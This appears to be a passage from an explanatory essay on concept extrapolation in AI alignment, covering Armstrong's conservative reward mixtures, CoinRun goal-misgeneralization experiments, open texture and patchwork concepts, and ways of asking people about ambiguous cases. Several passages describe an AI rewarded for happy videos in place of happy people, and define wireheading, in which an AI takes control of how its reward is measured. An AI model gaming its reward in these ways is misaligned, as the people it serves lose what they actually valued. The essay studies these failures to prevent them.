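A mixture can be an average of the candidate rewards or a sum of their logarithms, and the two can lead to very different actions. Suppose an AI can spend each dollar on 1 unit of happiness for real people or on 100 units of happy videos. The average is highest if it spends everything on videos. With logarithms, a share x of the budget for people scores

log(x) + log(100·(1 − x))

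which is highest at x = ½, however cheap the videos are. Armstrong suggested the logarithmic version in the interview. His reason is that people's preferences usually have diminishing returns. Nobody has a settled price for the Mona Lisa in human lives, but most of the prices people might give would lead neither to a world without art nor to one without people.

However, half the budget still goes to videos. If the list also contains happy photographs as a separate candidate, people get a third, and with n candidates sharing the budget, people get 1/n. So someone has to decide which candidates are different enough to count separately. If the list leaves out happy people, no mixture will help. Armstrong calls the conservative mixture a placeholder for a better method.

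### Experiments on choosing among extensions

In *CoinRun*, a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still went to the right end and often missed it. They missed it less often if the coin had appeared in random places more often during training.

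*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced a two-stage method for cases like this. It first uses unlabelled data from the new setting to learn several classifiers that agree on the labelled data but rely on different features, then uses a few labels to pick one. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues applied the same idea to the game of that name. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right. Their own agent also explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without rewards, and produced two candidate goals that matched "reach the right-hand end" and "reach the coin". It could then show a person a typical picture of success under each goal and let them choose. They tested all the agents on 50,000 new levels.

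| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Goal chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The blind agent gets the coin in over half the levels because the coin often lies in its path. The standard agent's extra 3.6 points probably come from avoiding obstacles. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the new agent went back for the coin. The plain average probably did no harm here because an agent can often reach both the coin and the right-hand end.

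The algorithm that generated the two goals is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it works, so outsiders can't tell whether it would find the right candidates in a more complicated setting. The game also has a right answer because its makers defined the reward as the coin.

Later work on image models tested varied training, the other remedy from the 2021 experiments. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two vision-language models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on pictures in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with a certain answer. As the training covered more kinds of misleading feature, the models did better on kinds they hadn't seen, but worse on ordinary pictures. This suggests that a model can learn to rely less on familiar correlations even when they are useful. The study doesn't test concept extrapolation, because these models don't produce a list of candidates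 for a person to choose from.

### Words with no rule for every case

In *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted 1968), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to expect that some cases have no answer. He asks what we should say about a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. We could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and nothing in our use of the word "cat" so far decides between them. Waismann called this feature of words open texture. As Margalit explains in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how a word applies in all possible situations, because we can't foresee them all.

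Open texture differs from vagueness. "An adequate supply" is vague, and the person in the waterworks could remove the vagueness by setting a threshold of 2 units, but she still wouldn't know what to count after the main bursts. Ogleznev's *The "Open Texture" of Empirical Concepts and Linguistic Anti-Reductionism of Friedrich Waismann* describes open texture as the possibility of vagueness, which remains even after we remove all the vagueness we know about. Someone building a map therefore can't cover every case in advance by writing longer definitions.

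On this view, an extension is wrong if it contradicts a settled case, and otherwise it is neither right nor wrong until people decide. One objection is that a case can seem open merely because we don't know enough. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. For maps, this is the difference between a state people haven't decided and one the map doesn't cover. The video case is open only for the AI, because its training data don't separate happy people from videos of them. People already know that a video of a happy person is not a happy person. The case of the patient who can no longer form memories stays open even for people who know all the facts.

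### Concepts as patches

Mark Wilson's book *Wandering Significance* (2006) describes many concepts as patchworks. Within each patch, people have a reliable way of using the word for the concept, and the rules change somewhat when they cross into a neighboring patch. *Critical Notice of Mark Wilson's Wandering Significance* (2009) emphasizes how much his view draws on examples from science and mathematics.

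Hardness is one of Wilson's examples. Geologists test it by seeing which mineral scratches which, and metalworkers press a hard tip into a surface and measure the dent it leaves. The metalworkers' test would rate rubber as extremely hard, because rubber springs back and almost no dent remains. Engineers therefore measure how far the tip sinks into rubber while it is pressing. The two pressing tests have different rules, but both measure how well a material resists pressure.

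The patchwork view gives a stricter test than open texture does. An extension is wrong if the concept no longer serves its purpose, even if the extension contradicts no settled case. For the burst main, the answer depends on that purpose. Someone who wants to know how fast the reservoir is emptying should count the water that leaves the works (3). Someone deciding whether the town needs water trucks should look at the worst-served house (0). "Supply" served both purposes while the pipe was intact, but they now need separate concepts.

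Another of Wilson's examples shows that chance can determine how people extend a word. People who have never seen an aircraft watch one fly over and call it a bird. If they had first found it crashed in the jungle, with people sheltering inside, they would have called it a house. Either way, they would feel they were just using the word as they always had. So a person's confidence that an extension is obvious is weak evidence that she would have extended the word the same way if she had first met the thing in different circumstances.

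### Found or chosen

Armstrong thinks extensions in physics tend to be unique because the underlying laws are simple and the older concepts were approximations to them. Inertial mass, for example, had one real successor when relativity replaced Newton's theory. But even in physics some concepts divide, such as temperature, which has one successor in the physics of energy and entropy and another in the study of how hot a day feels.

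Armstrong thinks human values, unlike physics, have no true essence to discover, so theory guarantees neither success nor failure in extending them. His example of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The men who wrote those words didn't intend that result, but he sees a fairly straight line from one to the other. Legal equality is another case. People's feelings about fairness are strong but inconsistent, and the law kept some of them and left others out. If people started again from the same feelings, he says, they might build a different concept.

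*Constituting What Counts* argues that humans and AI systems each build a picture of the world from their own position, and that the problem is to build a shared framework that relates the two pictures. On this view, whether an AI can learn the right ontology is the wrong question to ask about its trustworthiness. The paper proposes that humans decide which lasting things exist, and machines infer the processes that involve them. It bases this division on who is accountable for the result, and doesn't claim that machines couldn't make such decisions.

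Even if extending a concept is a choice, not every choice is acceptable. A statue of a smiling person isn't happy on any of these views. For harder cases, we could give groups of people the same new states in different orders and see whether they end up with the same extension. If they do, the old concept probably constrained the answer more than anyone could state, and an AI could learn the extension from them. If the answer depends on the order, as with the bird and the house, the AI should present the extension as a decision.

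People may also be able to keep such cases from arising. Armstrong notes that human rights have been relatively easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is fairly clear, and that the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the line is unclear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the concept of human rights would be harder to apply. People could draw the boundary widely enough to include such beings, or decide not to create them.

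### Too many extensions fit the old cases

In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan, the host, pointed out that the world always contains something new. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of payments, grows almost every day. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. We could extend that wish to the future by assuming that she will keep wanting a high balance, or that she will want a low one once the blockchain reaches a length it has not yet reached. Both extensions fit everything she has done so far, and the same ambiguity arises for every future length.

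Armstrong accepts that models splinter constantly but denies that useful extensions multiply as fast. He would ignore a reversal unless something in her behavior pointed to it, just as scientists ignore the theory that gravity will reverse next week. Filan replied that a cautious mixture still has to handle the reversed candidate. A wish and its opposite average to zero, so the AI would become indifferent to her balance. Taking logarithms doesn't help either, since a reward and its negative can't both be positive.

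Armstrong answers that each strange candidate in which she suddenly stops caring is matched by an equally plausible one in which she suddenly cares twice as much. Together with the ordinary extension, the pair gives weights of 1, 0 and 2, which average to 1. He also suggests pairing a full reversal with a doubling, which gives weights of 1, −1 and 2. Their average is ⅔, which still favors a high balance. But the result depends on which strange candidates we list and how much each counts in the average. Filan observed that these choices amount to a prior, a set of starting probabilities.

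Armstrong suggests several sources for the prior. Simpler extensions should count for more, though he doesn't want to rely on this heavily. Other human values don't reverse for no reason, so a reversal here would be surprising. People also have preferences about their own preferences, and most would reject such a reversal if asked. Finally, programmers can add rules by hand. He gives a 40% chance that some formula could define wireheading, in which an AI takes control of how its reward is measured instead of doing what the reward was for. If so, he would add the formula to the method, which would exclude happy videos without asking anyone.

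These replies work well for the blockchain, because nobody thinks it matters. They help less when people disagree about whether a new feature matters, as with a patient's memory, because the weights in the prior are then value judgements.

### Asking about states that people can't describe

In the *CoinRun* experiment, a person could choose between two goals because she could recognize a picture of each. An advanced AI may find that two of its internal concepts, neither of which has a human name or a picture, no longer apply to the same situations. If the AI asks her which one she wants, her answer may depend mostly on how it described them.

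Averaging a person's answers removes random error only if she has a preference for them to vary around. Suppose the AI asks her 11 times, each time with a different description, and she effectively tosses a coin. One option will always get a majority, which the AI could record as her preference. Requiring at least 9 matching answers would be better, because coin tosses would produce that only about 7% of the time. Even consistent answers could reflect a bias that all the descriptions share, so different people should write the descriptions.

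Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap for today's systems and doesn't expect it to work for AI that is much smarter than we are. One alternative is to predict what people would say under better conditions, but "better conditions" is another concept that has to extend to new cases. He also notes that if we knew the true human value function, we could count feedback as reliable exactly when it agreed with that function. Without that function, the AI has to use other signs to judge whether an answer is reliable, such as whether the answer stays the same when the situation is described differently.

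### When the extension changes the value

An extension of a concept can agree with every old case and still replace what people cared about. Franklin and colleagues want to preserve as much meaning as possible, but a concept may have several meanings to preserve. For example, defining death as brain death keeps its permanence but gives up the simple measurement. Armstrong concedes that we rely on our values to judge whether a value has been extended well, and that this judgement also has to extend to new situations.

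Extending a concept in small steps can hide a choice. Suppose the AI trained on happy videos moves from its training room to a whole city while its model contains only what cameras show. The one natural extension of its reward is a reward for smiles on camera. Later, its model gains a feature for the people themselves. If the AI checks this feature against the city reward, it finds no ambiguity, because that reward was clearly about cameras. It finds the ambiguity only if it goes back to the original videos, in which smiles and happiness always occurred together.

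When an AI extends a human concept, it should test each new extension against the original cases as well as the latest version of the concept. Armstrong takes a similar approach to the example of an AI that has to collect diamonds in a very different future, which he thinks comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He would go back to the conditions in which people first collected diamonds, where their preferences were clear, and extend the concept from there.

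But the original cases can't be the only authority. An AI that extended "all men are created equal" only from what its writers accepted in 1776 might never have concluded that women should vote, because people reached that conclusion through more than a century of argument about intermediate cases. The AI needs the original cases to notice that a concept has become ambiguous, and a record of later decisions to help resolve the ambiguity. In the waterworks, the operator would keep the readings from before the burst and a record of what the person decided "supply" should mean afterwards. If the next burst contaminates the water in half the houses, the AI can see that neither covers the case and ask the person again.
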